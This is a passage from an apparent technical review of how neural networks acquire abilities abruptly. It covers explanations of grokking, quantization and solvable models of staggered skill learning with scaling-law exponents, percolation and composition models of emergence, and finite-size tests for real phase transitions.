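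To test the first model, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting from 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The networks began to learn the cubic term at a noise level of about 0.18, and the onset became sharper as the networks grew. A fixed kernel would need roughly 500,000 examples to learn it. Rubin and colleagues attribute the networks' smaller data requirement to the linear term, which is easy to learn and aligns the hidden units with the relevant direction, much like the first step of a staircase function.

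The calculations explain a sudden change in features better than they explain grokking's delay. They replace sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory of modular addition also uses every possible equation as training data. Rubin and colleagues report that the feature learning also occurs with finite data sets, where the gap exists. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at several system sizes, but whether grokking in trained transformers is first-order is still open.

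### Other explanations of the delay

Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to the size of the weights. In their account, the training loss is low for any sufficiently large weight norm (the overall length of the weight vector), but the test loss is low only in a middle range of norms. A network with large initial weights fits its training data quickly but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range. The gradient from the training data has almost vanished by then, so the time needed is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay.

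This explains why weight decay matters so much in many experiments, but it can't fully explain grokking. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay in both polynomial regression and modular arithmetic, and the weight norm increased during training.

Varma and colleagues (2023) reverse the causal order. They argue that a network builds a memorising circuit quickly and a generalising circuit slowly, and that the generalising circuit needs smaller weights for the same output. Weight decay then favours it, and the norm falls because the network has found a more efficient solution. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, find some truth in both accounts. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by ten can leave the output unchanged, but an update of a given size then has a tenth of the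 effect. Lyle and colleagues therefore held the norm fixed and raised the learning rate instead. They could trigger grokking at any point in training, and the learning rates that did so also changed the hidden features fastest. Weight norm may therefore matter partly because it controls how fast the network learns features, as Kumar and colleagues also argue.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares memorising to cooling a liquid so fast that it freezes into a disordered glass, and generalising to the glass's slow relaxation towards a more stable state. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found many more weight settings that generalise than memorise, and no bottleneck between the two groups. This differs from a first-order transition, in which a region of improbable states separates the two phases. Zhang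 and colleagues also built an optimiser based on a sampling method from physics. It eliminated grokking and found generalising solutions with large weights, which is further evidence against explanations that rely only on the weight norm.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues instead that random noise in training eventually pushes a network out of a metastable state. Its examples are deep linear networks, which cannot memorise the training sample in these tasks. With sparse data, they still show a gap between training and test error that closes abruptly. But noise can't explain the polynomial experiments of Kumar and colleagues, because those experiments used plain gradient descent without random batches.

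Feature learning isn't always necessary either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden features to change. The paper on noise-driven escape suggests that the term "grokking" may cover several mechanisms that look alike, and the conflicting counterexamples make this likely. Feature learning remains the best-supported explanation of grokking in the neural networks where researchers have directly varied how fast features are learned.

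### Repeated data and one-pass pretraining

Power and colleagues' network had gone through its training set about 110,000 times by the end of the division experiment. Most language models go through their pretraining text about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out. When every example is new, the loss on an example before the update already measures generalisation, because a network that had only memorised earlier examples would do badly on it. Training and test loss therefore cannot separate as they do in grokking. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data.

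This difference affects where to look for warning signs. In grokking, the training loss is already very low when generalisation begins, so it is a poor indicator of the change. In one-pass training, an ability that helps predict the text should lower the training loss on the relevant tokens when it appears, even if the drop is not visible in the average over all tokens. A weak signal that grows during a plateau models such an ability better than a network that escapes from memorisation. Grokking is more relevant when developers train repeatedly on a small data set, or when the same passage occurs many times in the pretraining text.

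Some researchers use "grokking" more broadly. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) test models on pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical correctness, and identify the shortest phrase that contains the difference. Pretraining has no separate training and validation sets, so they construct substitutes based on the model's exposure to these phrases. They find delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena, after which the model's internal representations of grammar predict correctness better. The delay is between familiar and unfamiliar phrases within a single stream of text, and it doesn't require the model to have fitted a fixed data set first.

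## How many sharp skill acquisitions add up to a smooth loss curve

A language model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly, as long as there are many skills and each affects only a small share of the text. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a formula for the loss. It assumes that skills arrive in abrupt steps, which later work derives from gradient descent.

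### From skill frequencies to a power law

Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a rule, such as how to continue a numbered list, and a network either has it or lacks it. Skill number k helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant. Networks learn the skills in order of frequency. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount.

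A network that has learned the first n skills still has a high loss on tokens that need the others. The sum of p_k over all k above n is proportional to n^(−α), so the part of the loss above its floor also falls as n^(−α). Learning skill n removes only about α/n of that remaining part. With α = 0.4, the hundredth skill reduces it by about 0.4 per cent, which is too small a drop to see on a plot.

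Further assumptions relate n to model size, data and training steps. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If a network needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

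### Evidence from parity networks and language models

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues invented the multitask sparse parity task. Each input begins with 500 control bits, and the position of the single 1 among them selects one of 500 subtasks. The other 100 bits are random, and each subtask is to compute the parity of its own fixed set of three of them. Subtask k occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so α = 0.4.

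In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, as it does for a single parity. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell roughly as a power law in width, number of examples and training steps. This shows that many separate drops can add up to a smooth loss curve when the data have the right structure.

The exponents fit less well. The loss fell with training steps as a power of about 0.45, while the formula gives 0.29. This is partly because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected, with learning time proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of 1/p_k. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the exponents on this task change with the settings of the optimiser ADAM. For the best-performing settings, they tend to lie between α/(α+1) and α, which a competing model predicts. Skill frequencies alone therefore don't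 determine the exponent.

Nobody has a list of the skills that language requires. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a family of public language models, on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smaller models, the loss fell as N^(−0.083). They left out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. At that rate, halving the loss above its floor would take about 4,200 times as many skills. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. They interpret this to mean that most tokens depend on several skills.

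This interpretation is hard to refute because a sum of enough small steps can approximate any smooth decline. Michaud and colleagues admit that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also admit that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they trained each model size only once.

They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and computed the gradient of the loss on each one with respect to the model's weights. Then they grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that the model uses the same internal mechanism for them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If group sizes reflect skill frequencies, they should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

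The agreement is weak evidence. Since α is the absolute value of this power, minus one, the measurement is consistent with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. On the parity data, where the true power was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

More recent studies look for abrupt learning in parts of the loss. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) separated a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that weren't visible in the average loss. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, during training and across model sizes. These results support the idea that models learn some skills abruptly, but they don't show that everything a model learns is discrete, an assumption that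 Michaud and colleagues call probably their riskiest.

### An equation for each skill

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, kept the multitask parity data and replaced the network with a model they could solve. Let i be the subtask that the control bits select and x the remaining bits. The skill function g_k(i, x) is the parity of skill k's three bits, written as +1 or −1, if i = k, and zero otherwise. The target is S · Σ g_k, where S is a constant that sets the size of the labels, and the model is

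f(i, x) = Σ a_k b_k g_k(i, x),

with two adjustable weights for each of the N most frequent skills. The strength of a skill is R_k = a_k b_k, which equals S once the model has fully learned it.

Only one skill function is nonzero for any input, so the squared error splits into a separate term for each skill. Each pair of weights then behaves like the earlier example of two weights in a row, at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency. With plenty of data, a learning rate η and equal starting weights, the strength obeys

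dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k).

The growth is slow at first because R_k is small, and slows again as R_k approaches S. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R_k(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2η p_k S t)).

Nam and colleagues credit Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014), who had derived the same curve for linear networks with one hidden layer. In those networks, the data's input-output correlations split into independent patterns, and the strength of each pattern sets how fast the network learns it.

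Time appears in the solution only in the product p_k t, so if all skills start at the same strength, a rarer skill follows the same curve on a stretched time axis. For α = 0.6, the frequencies fall as k^(−1.6), so the second skill takes 2^1.6 ≈ 3 times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth takes 5^1.6 ≈ 13 times as long. The table assumes five skills, each starting at a thousandth of its final strength, and uses the time the first skill takes to reach half strength as its unit of time.

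| Skill | Share of examples | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 6% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 5% | 9.0 | 13.1 | 17.3 |

The second skill begins to rise only after the first is nearly learned, but the fourth begins before the third is complete. The overlap increases further down a long list. When the hundredth skill is half learned, about 40 skills are between 10 and 90 per cent learned. The average loss is smooth because each step is small and many steps happen at once.

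The model also yields power laws for the loss, and the exponents for time, data and parameters match those in the quantization model.

| Limiting resource | Loss proportional to | Loss left after a tenfold increase, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time t | t^(−α/(α+1)) | 42% |
| Examples D | D^(−α/(α+1)) | 42% |
| Parameters N | N^(−α) | 25% |
| Compute C = N · t | C^(−α/(α+2)) | 59% |

A fixed compute budget C is best used by training just long enough to learn all N skills. That takes a time proportional to N^(α+1), so C grows as N^(α+2). Since the loss falls as N^(−α), it falls with compute as C^(−α/(α+2)).

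None of these exponents depends on the S-shaped curve. Nam and colleagues show this by replacing each product a_k b_k with a single weight. Every skill then grows fastest at the start and has no plateau, but all four exponents stay the same. A power law in the total loss is therefore not evidence that a network learns its skills abruptly. To test whether it does, researchers have to look at each skill separately.

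### A test with five skills

The solvable model is given the skill functions, whereas a real network has to discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on five skills with α = 0.6. Each skill depended on three of 32 bits. To account for this discovery, they added one constant for each resource, estimated from a separate network that learned only one skill. That network learned 22 times more slowly than the solvable model and needed about 800 examples and four hidden units.

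With these constants fixed, the theory has to predict when all five skills appear. For example, a training set needs about 1,350 examples in total to contain 800 of the most frequent skill, but about 17,700 to contain 800 of the fifth.

The predicted curves roughly matched the network's curves as training time, data or width varied. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because the hidden units that contribute to a skill learn at different speeds. It also learned less than predicted from few examples, so its performance rose more abruptly as data increased.

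The results for width were the noisiest. With ten hidden units, the theory predicts that the network will learn the first two skills fully and the third to half strength. In eight of ten runs, the network learned the first two, and the third reached between 52 and 92 per cent of full strength. In one of the other two runs, it learned the fourth skill instead of the third, and in the other it missed the second but learned the third. The network usually learned more frequent skills first, but not in every run.

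Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five skills with α = 0.9 and recorded when each reached 5 per cent of its final strength. The time for the kth skill grew as k^1.9, as predicted, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first. They tested only training time, but the result suggests that the pattern is not specific to two-layer networks.

### Why the fit does not predict unknown skills

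The experimenters chose the skills and their frequencies, and a constant from one skill works for the other four because they made all the skills equally hard. If one subtask used four relevant bits instead of three, it would need roughly 32 times as many examples, by the earlier estimate for parities. That outweighs the 13-fold difference in frequency between the first and fifth skills, so a common but difficult skill could be learned after a rare and easy one.

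The skills also never interact, because each input involves exactly one of them. The theory can predict when a network will learn a skill that someone has already defined, counted in the data and compared in difficulty with a known skill, but it can't identify a skill that nobody has thought of. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This estimate would account for frequency but not difficulty, and someone would still need to know what to count.

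*Coupled Scaling* (2026) raises a related problem with applying such models to published benchmark results. The exact models follow the components of a single target, while benchmarks usually compare scores on different tasks. A trained model's score on one task doesn't show which components it has learned, so it may be impossible to match a benchmark to a skill in the theory.

### Staggered transitions from gradient descent itself

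Nam and colleagues' model has the skill functions built in, and their independence follows from the design of the data. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that a network can find its skills one by one without either advantage. Their target is a sum of many single-index functions,

y = Σ a_p σ(v_p · x), with a_p ∝ p^(−β) and β > 1/2.

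The inputs are Gaussian, and the unknown directions v_p are mutually perpendicular. The function σ is even and has an information exponent above 2, so each direction has a long plateau. Every example involves all the directions, and the strength a_p plays the role of frequency. The student is a two-layer network that learns both layers together in a single pass through the data.

The student learns each direction around a time T_p, which is roughly proportional to p^β for a fixed learning rate. Its overlap with the direction stays close to zero until just before T_p and is close to one just after. As the input dimension d grows, the transition takes up a vanishing fraction of T_p. The total loss nevertheless follows a power law, t^(−(2β−1)/β), until the student runs out of hidden units.

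Ren and colleagues show that the result holds despite two effects that could undermine independence: one hidden unit could be pulled towards several directions, or several units towards the same one. While the weights are small, the units hardly influence one another. Once a unit has learned a direction, that direction no longer contributes to the error and so stops attracting the remaining units.

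The learning rate changes the exponent. If the experimenter knows the number of examples in advance and chooses the learning rate to suit it, learning direction p takes a number of examples proportional to p^(2β), and the exponent becomes (2β − 1)/(2β). Setting 2β = α + 1 turns this into α/(α+1), the exponent in Nam and colleagues' model, even though later skills are rarer in that model and weaker in this one.

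The proof requires the number of directions to be at most a small power of d. In a simulation with d = 2,048 and 1,024 directions, far more than the proof covers, the loss still fell with compute at roughly the predicted rate, but the simulation used the exact average gradient instead of estimating it from random examples. The theory also assumes uncorrelated inputs and excludes targets with an information exponent of 2. A companion paper by Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues covers those targets for quadratic activation functions.

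Because the directions are perpendicular, learning one doesn't help the student learn another, as it would in a staircase function. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that language models reliably acquire composite skills after their component skills. Neither solvable model explains this order.

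## Percolation and composition models of shared structure

Models that treat skills as independent can't explain why several abilities sometimes improve together, or how a network can handle combinations absent from its training data. Percolation theory, which describes how separate links join into one large cluster, offers an explanation for both. Lubana and colleagues use it to model how a network learns which words belong together. A simpler explanation for some sharp improvements is that many tasks need several skills at once, so a network fails until all of them are fairly reliable.

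### When links join into one cluster

Suppose a neural network is trained on sentences that pair entities, such as "man" and "lawyer", with properties, such as "walks" and "stoic". These pairings can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each entity and property and a link between any two that a sentence pairs. After sentences about a walking man, a walking lawyer and a stoic lawyer, a path runs from "man" through "walks" and "lawyer" to "stoic". The network could use this path to infer that a man can be stoic, even though no sentence paired the two.

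Let there be E entities and K properties, and let each possible link be present with probability p. If we follow a link from an entity to a property, that property has about pE links to other entities, and each of those has about pK links to further properties. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of properties we reach by about p²EK. Below one, this factor makes the search die out, and all clusters stay small. Above one, the search can continue until it has covered a fixed share of the graph, however large the graph is. The percolation threshold lies where the factor equals one:

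p_c ≈ 1/√(EK).

Since there are EK possible links, about √(EK) of them are present at the threshold. For 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible links, or 0.25 per cent. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the threshold to about 800 links.

The table shows how quickly the indirect connections grow. The last column gives the limit for very large graphs with 20 properties per entity.

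| Links present | Multiple of the threshold | Pairs with a direct link | Pairs joined by some path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.12% | close to 0 |
| 600 | 1.5 | 0.37% | 18% |
| 800 | 2 | 0.50% | 33% |
| 1,200 | 3 | 0.75% | 49% |

This growth is steep but continuous. Just above the threshold, the cluster's shares of the entities and of the properties each grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold. The share of connected pairs is their product, so it grows as the square of that distance and starts slowly.

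### A definition with three conditions

Lubana and colleagues think that researchers have applied the word "emergence" to unrelated mechanisms. They call an ability emergent, as data, compute or parameters grow, if it meets three conditions:

- Performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the ability.
- Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
- The network learns a regularity in the data, and the sudden progress on the ability correlates directly with learning it.

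A score that jumps only because of a harsh grading rule would not qualify, because the model would not have learned a new regularity when the score jumped. But the paper deliberately leaves "regularity" informal, which makes the definition hard to apply to web text, where nobody has a list of the regularities. An earlier version of the paper required "nonlinear" improvement. The version published in 2025 requires "discontinuous" improvement, which fits the paper's own theory less well because percolation is a continuous transition.

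Complexity scientists use the word "emergence" differently. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines a system's properties as emergent when a few effective variables can describe them in place of the system's detailed mechanism. By that standard, a network that abruptly learned a rule would not show emergence unless it could then be described more simply.

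### An artificial language

Lubana and colleagues invented a language so that they would know its regularities. A grammar generates sequences of parts of speech, and words then fill the slots. Rules they call type constraints exclude sentences such as "the telephone walked". Relative constraints determine which subjects and objects suit a verb, and descriptive constraints determine which properties suit an entity.

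The standard version has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, as in the worked example. Any property of a class suits any entity in it, but in the training sentences each entity appears with only a random 15 per cent of its class's properties (270). If the network also accepts the other 85 per cent, that shows it has learned the class.

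They trained a two-layer transformer on a fresh batch of 128 sentences at every step and averaged the results over three seeds. The task was free generation (writing any valid sentence) in 80 per cent of the examples, unscrambling a sentence in 10 per cent, and conditional generation (writing a sentence that contains given words) in the remaining 10 per cent.

The network learned in three phases:

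| Phase | Begins after about | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100 steps | Sentences become grammatical |
| Relative constraints | 1,000 steps | Choice of subjects and objects goes from almost always wrong to almost always right |
| Descriptive constraints | 10,000 steps | Choice of properties begins to improve on guessing |

Soon after the network learned the relative constraints, it suddenly improved at unscrambling and conditional generation. Most of this gain came from sentences about actions, which don't require knowing an entity's properties. The network still chose the right properties only slightly more than 10 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among 10 classes. In the last phase, this figure rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps and reached 30 to 35 per cent. The network also improved at unscrambling descriptive sentences after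 a short delay.

The loss on the individual tasks also fell at these points, so the scoring rules did not create the changes. The loss dropped clearly when the network learned the relative constraints, but only slightly at the start of the last phase. The change at that point in the share of words the network put in the right place is visible only on an enlarged plot.

### Evidence that the network inferred the classes

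Lubana and colleagues argue that memorised pairs could not explain a score of 30 to 35 per cent. They put the ceiling for a memorising network at 10 per cent for guessing plus the share of a class's pairs that the network has learned. If the network must see a pair four times to learn it, the ceiling is about 15 per cent after 10,000 steps. The ceiling can never exceed 25 per cent, because only 15 per cent of the pairs occur in training.

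This argument would work if the experimenter chose the test pairs at random. In free generation, the pairs come from the network's own output, so a network that had memorised a few properties of each entity could score well by generating text about only those properties.

The paper's appendix has better evidence. Lubana and colleagues compared the probabilities the network assigned to sentences with pairs from its training data and to sentences with pairs drawn from the whole class. Most pairs in the second group never occurred in training, yet the network assigned those sentences only very slightly lower probabilities. When it learned the type constraints, it began to assign much lower probabilities to sentences that mixed classes. The network had therefore learned something about the classes beyond the pairs in its training data.

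### How well the square root fits

If percolation causes the last phase, the time at which that phase starts should grow in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied that number from 14,800 to 38,800, in steps of 1,600. Over this range, the start time should increase by a factor of 1.6 if it follows the square-root rule, or 2.6 if it is proportional to the number of properties.

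The descriptive phase did start later with more properties. The network learned the grammar and the relative constraints at the same time as before, so the larger vocabulary had not slowed all learning. To estimate the exponent, Lubana and colleagues divided the number of steps by different powers of the number of properties and looked for the power that made the curves line up. For the correctness of the network's descriptions, that power was 0.5, as predicted, and it stayed the same when they doubled the number of entities.

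They judged this fit by eye and reported no error range. For another measure, the average probability of a valid property in free generation, they say the best power could lie between 0.5 and 1, although the transition points line up better at 0.5. The results therefore support a delay that grows more slowly than the number of properties, but they don't establish that it grows exactly as the square root.

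The unscrambling results don't fit the percolation model. The point at which the network began to unscramble descriptive sentences moved with a power of about 1.5, or 1.4 when Lubana and colleagues fitted a bent line to each curve. With 1,800 entities, the power was close to 2. They suspect that the network also has to learn a separate mechanism for unscrambling, but the published version still doesn't explain the exponent. Percolation therefore explains when the network learns the shared structure, but not when it can do a task that uses it.

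### Sightings, paths and natural text

The theory assumes that the network learns a link as soon as it sees the pair. The paper estimates that about a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, or 32 per step. The 10 classes together need about 4,000 links to reach the threshold, so they should reach it after about 130 steps. The network's descriptions began to improve only after about 10,000 steps.

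If a link instead counts only after four sightings, the number that Lubana and colleagues assume in their memorisation estimate, the threshold comes after about 7,300 steps, which is much closer to the observed start. But most pairs must then occur about once before enough of them have occurred four times, so the delay grows differently. Over the tested range, the start should move later by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 1.6. Requiring repeated sightings therefore gets the time roughly right but the exponent badly wrong, whereas the simple theory has the opposite problem. A slow network could still follow the square root if it needed a fixed multiple of the threshold number of links, but nobody has derived such a multiple.

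The theory also assumes that the network can follow paths of any length. If it could use only one intermediate entity, as in the path from "man" to "stoic", the number of links it needed would grow as (EK)^(2/3), and the transition would start later by a factor of 1.9. The published curves may not be precise enough to rule this out. A path also shows that the data contain enough information for an inference, but not that gradient descent will find a way to use it. Similarly, message passing for the perceptron needs more examples than the task itself requires.

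Natural text raises a further problem because its classes can share properties. In the artificial language, no property belongs to two classes, so a path between two words always means that they belong together. In English, men and telephones can both be heavy, and a single shared property like this joins the two classes. A network that relied on paths alone would then infer that telephones walk. To separate the classes, it would have to detect that links are denser within a class than between classes. According to the earlier version of the paper, the threshold for detecting such groups scales in the same way as the percolation threshold. Applying the formula to a language model would still require deciding what the entities, properties and classes are, and then counting them.

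### Tasks that need several skills at once

Some tasks may improve sharply simply because they need several skills. If a network performs each of m skills correctly with probability p, and failures are independent, it succeeds at the whole task with probability p^m. This is the same formula as for exact match, with skills in place of tokens.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this idea on diffusion models, which generate images from noise. The images showed circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small. The training data contained four of the eight combinations: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one attribute. The network learned the other four in order of how many attributes separated them from the training examples, so small blue triangles came last. Its ability to produce new combinations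 appeared suddenly, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to skills multiplying together. However, the multiplication is partly built into their score, because they defined accuracy as the product of the probabilities of getting the shape, colour and size right.

As with exact match, success at the whole task can rise steeply while each skill improves smoothly. But a sum with one wrong digit can be given partial credit, whereas partial success at a composite task may be worth nothing. For example, a program with five working parts and one broken part may not run, however it is scored. The program's sudden success is real for the user, even if nothing abrupt happened inside the network. It should also be easier to foresee than a percolation transition if someone knows which skills the task combines and can test them in smaller models.

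### Combining skills as the loss falls

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) also studies combinations of skills, but doesn't assume that failures are independent. It assumes that understanding any piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a long list. It also assumes that a model's error rate on questions about the texts is proportional to its excess loss, which is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest achievable value.

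Because skills are spread at random across texts, no small set of texts can contain most of the texts for many different skills. A model that makes few mistakes could therefore still fail on most texts that need one particular skill, but it can't do so for many skills at once. For example, if a model makes mistakes on a tenth of the texts and every text needs eight skills, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most about 31 per cent on at least 80 per cent of the skills.

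Arora and Goyal extend the guarantee to pairs of skills by joining the texts in pairs. A joined text counts as misunderstood if the model makes a mistake on either half, so the error rate at most doubles. Halving the loss brings the error rate back to its old value, which gives the model the same guarantee for pairs of skills that it previously had for single skills. Under the scaling law they use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, and so doubles the number of skills that a model can combine at a given reliability.

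This agrees with simply multiplying the success rates on single skills when errors are rare. If a model's success rate on single skills rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its success rate on pairs becomes about 90 per cent. The result also implies that models can handle combinations they have never seen. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four, far more than a training corpus could cover.

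But this doubling is steady rather than sudden, and Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" the more accurate term. Their theory starts from the average loss, and they say it cannot predict how fast the loss falls in a particular field, such as finance or science. It therefore does not predict the scale at which a particular ability will appear.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) combines composition with percolation by representing skills as nodes in a graph. A language model can combine m skills if paths connect them all. The probability of this is at least γ^m, where γ is the largest cluster's share of the skills. The percolation threshold is an average of one link per skill.

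| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the largest cluster | Lower bound for a five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

If actual success is close to this bound, the score on a test that needs five skills will stay near zero well after the large cluster has formed. A benchmark that mixes tasks with different numbers of skills averages several such curves, so its score rises more gradually. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) takes a related approach and links two learned skills if they occur in the same text. It assumes that a model learns each skill independently with the same probability, so it shares a weakness with the models of independent skills.

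### Percolation as a description of data

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) applies percolation to the data itself. It models data as randomly occupied points on a high-dimensional lattice, where neighbouring occupied points form clusters. At the percolation threshold, the number of clusters of a given size falls as a power law in that size. This may explain the unequal skill frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had to assume.

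*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) uses a similar lattice to classify the features that networks learn, and finds qualitative agreement with studies of trained networks. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) proposes data at the percolation threshold as a test case for methods of studying a network's internal workings. In these models, percolation describes how data are arranged, whereas Lubana and colleagues use it to describe which connections a network has seen so far. A data set can therefore be at a percolation threshold without any sudden change occurring during training.

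## Tests that separate a real transition from a steep curve

Percolation, like other phase transitions, is sharp only in an infinite system, so a single steep curve can't show that a finite network has gone through a transition. The evidence has to come from how the curve changes as the system grows, and the solvable models show which changes to look for.

### How the width depends on size

In the single-index model with information exponent k, the overlap m starts near 1/√d and obeys dm/dt = m^(k−1). We define the final drop in the loss as the period when m rises from 0.1 to 1. For k = 3, this takes 10 − 1 = 9 units of time, out of √d − 1 for the whole run. For k = 2, it takes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units out of ½ ln d.

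| Information exponent | Share of the run taken by the drop, d = 10,000 | Same, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.01% |

As d grows, the drop takes up a smaller share of the run because the plateau before it gets longer, while the drop itself never gets faster in these units. For k = 3 the share falls as 1/√d, so a plot of the whole run approaches a step. For k = 2 the share also tends to zero, but it reaches 1 per cent only at d = 10²⁰⁰, so no one will ever see a sharp transition of this kind. For k = 1 the curve does not sharpen.

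An exact-match score can sharpen without any change in the network. With ten-token answers, the score rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.79 to 0.99. With 100-token answers, the same rise occurs between 0.977 and 0.999. Longer answers can make this step arbitrarily narrow while the loss per token stays smooth. On a logarithmic axis of model size, however, longer answers shift the curve without making it steeper, so increasing answer length is not equivalent to increasing system size.

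### A checklist

These cases suggest five checks for a claimed transition in a trained network:

- Before the experiment, name the control parameter, the order parameter, the measure of size and the results that would refute the claim. Someone who searches through enough statistics will find a break in one of them.
- Look at the loss on the examples that require the ability, instead of the average loss or a strict score.
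- Repeat the experiment at several sizes and change as little else as possible.
- Check whether the width of the change, relative to where it happens, keeps shrinking. Physicists call a change that stays rounded at every size a crossover.
- Before calling the transition first-order, look for hysteresis (the outcome depends on where the system started) or coexistence (two distinct states occur under the same conditions).

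The noisy perceptron shows hysteresis clearly, since a student that starts far from the teacher can get stuck, while one that starts with the teacher's weights keeps them. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect in a trained two-layer network as the penalty on large weights increases. Networks trained from scratch at each setting lost their accuracy at a lower penalty than networks that started from the weights learned at the previous setting. Near the threshold, only some of the networks trained from scratch collapsed to a trivial solution.

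Two clusters of training runs are evidence of coexistence only if they persist as training continues. In the single-index model with k = 3, a run that starts with an overlap of 0.01 escapes the plateau at about time 100, and one that starts at 0.02 escapes at about time 50. At time 75, the first still has an overlap of 0.04 and the second has finished. A snapshot at that time would show two separate groups, although the model has no metastable state.

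### A finite-size test of grokking

Physicists have standard tools for the check on width. One is the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets denote averages over repeated measurements. In a magnet, U is zero if m fluctuates around zero like a Gaussian variable, and two thirds if m always has the same magnitude. As the magnet grows, U approaches zero above the critical temperature and two thirds below it. At the critical temperature it stays close to one intermediate value for all sizes, so the curves for different sizes cross there. Another tool is the variance of m, multiplied by the size of the system, which is a measure of susceptibility. Its peak grows without limit at a continuous transition and levels off at a crossover.

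Bi and colleagues applied both tools to transformers that learned addition modulo a prime p. They used p as the system size and kept the network the same. The control parameter was the fraction of the addition table in the training set. For the order parameter, they took the network's internal representations of held-out examples and divided the variance along the five strongest directions by the variance along all the others. The logarithm of this ratio rises when the representations condense into a few patterns. They trained networks from 50 random seeds at each of ten fractions for thirteen primes from 53 to 251, then repeated the analysis with six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven closely spaced fractions.

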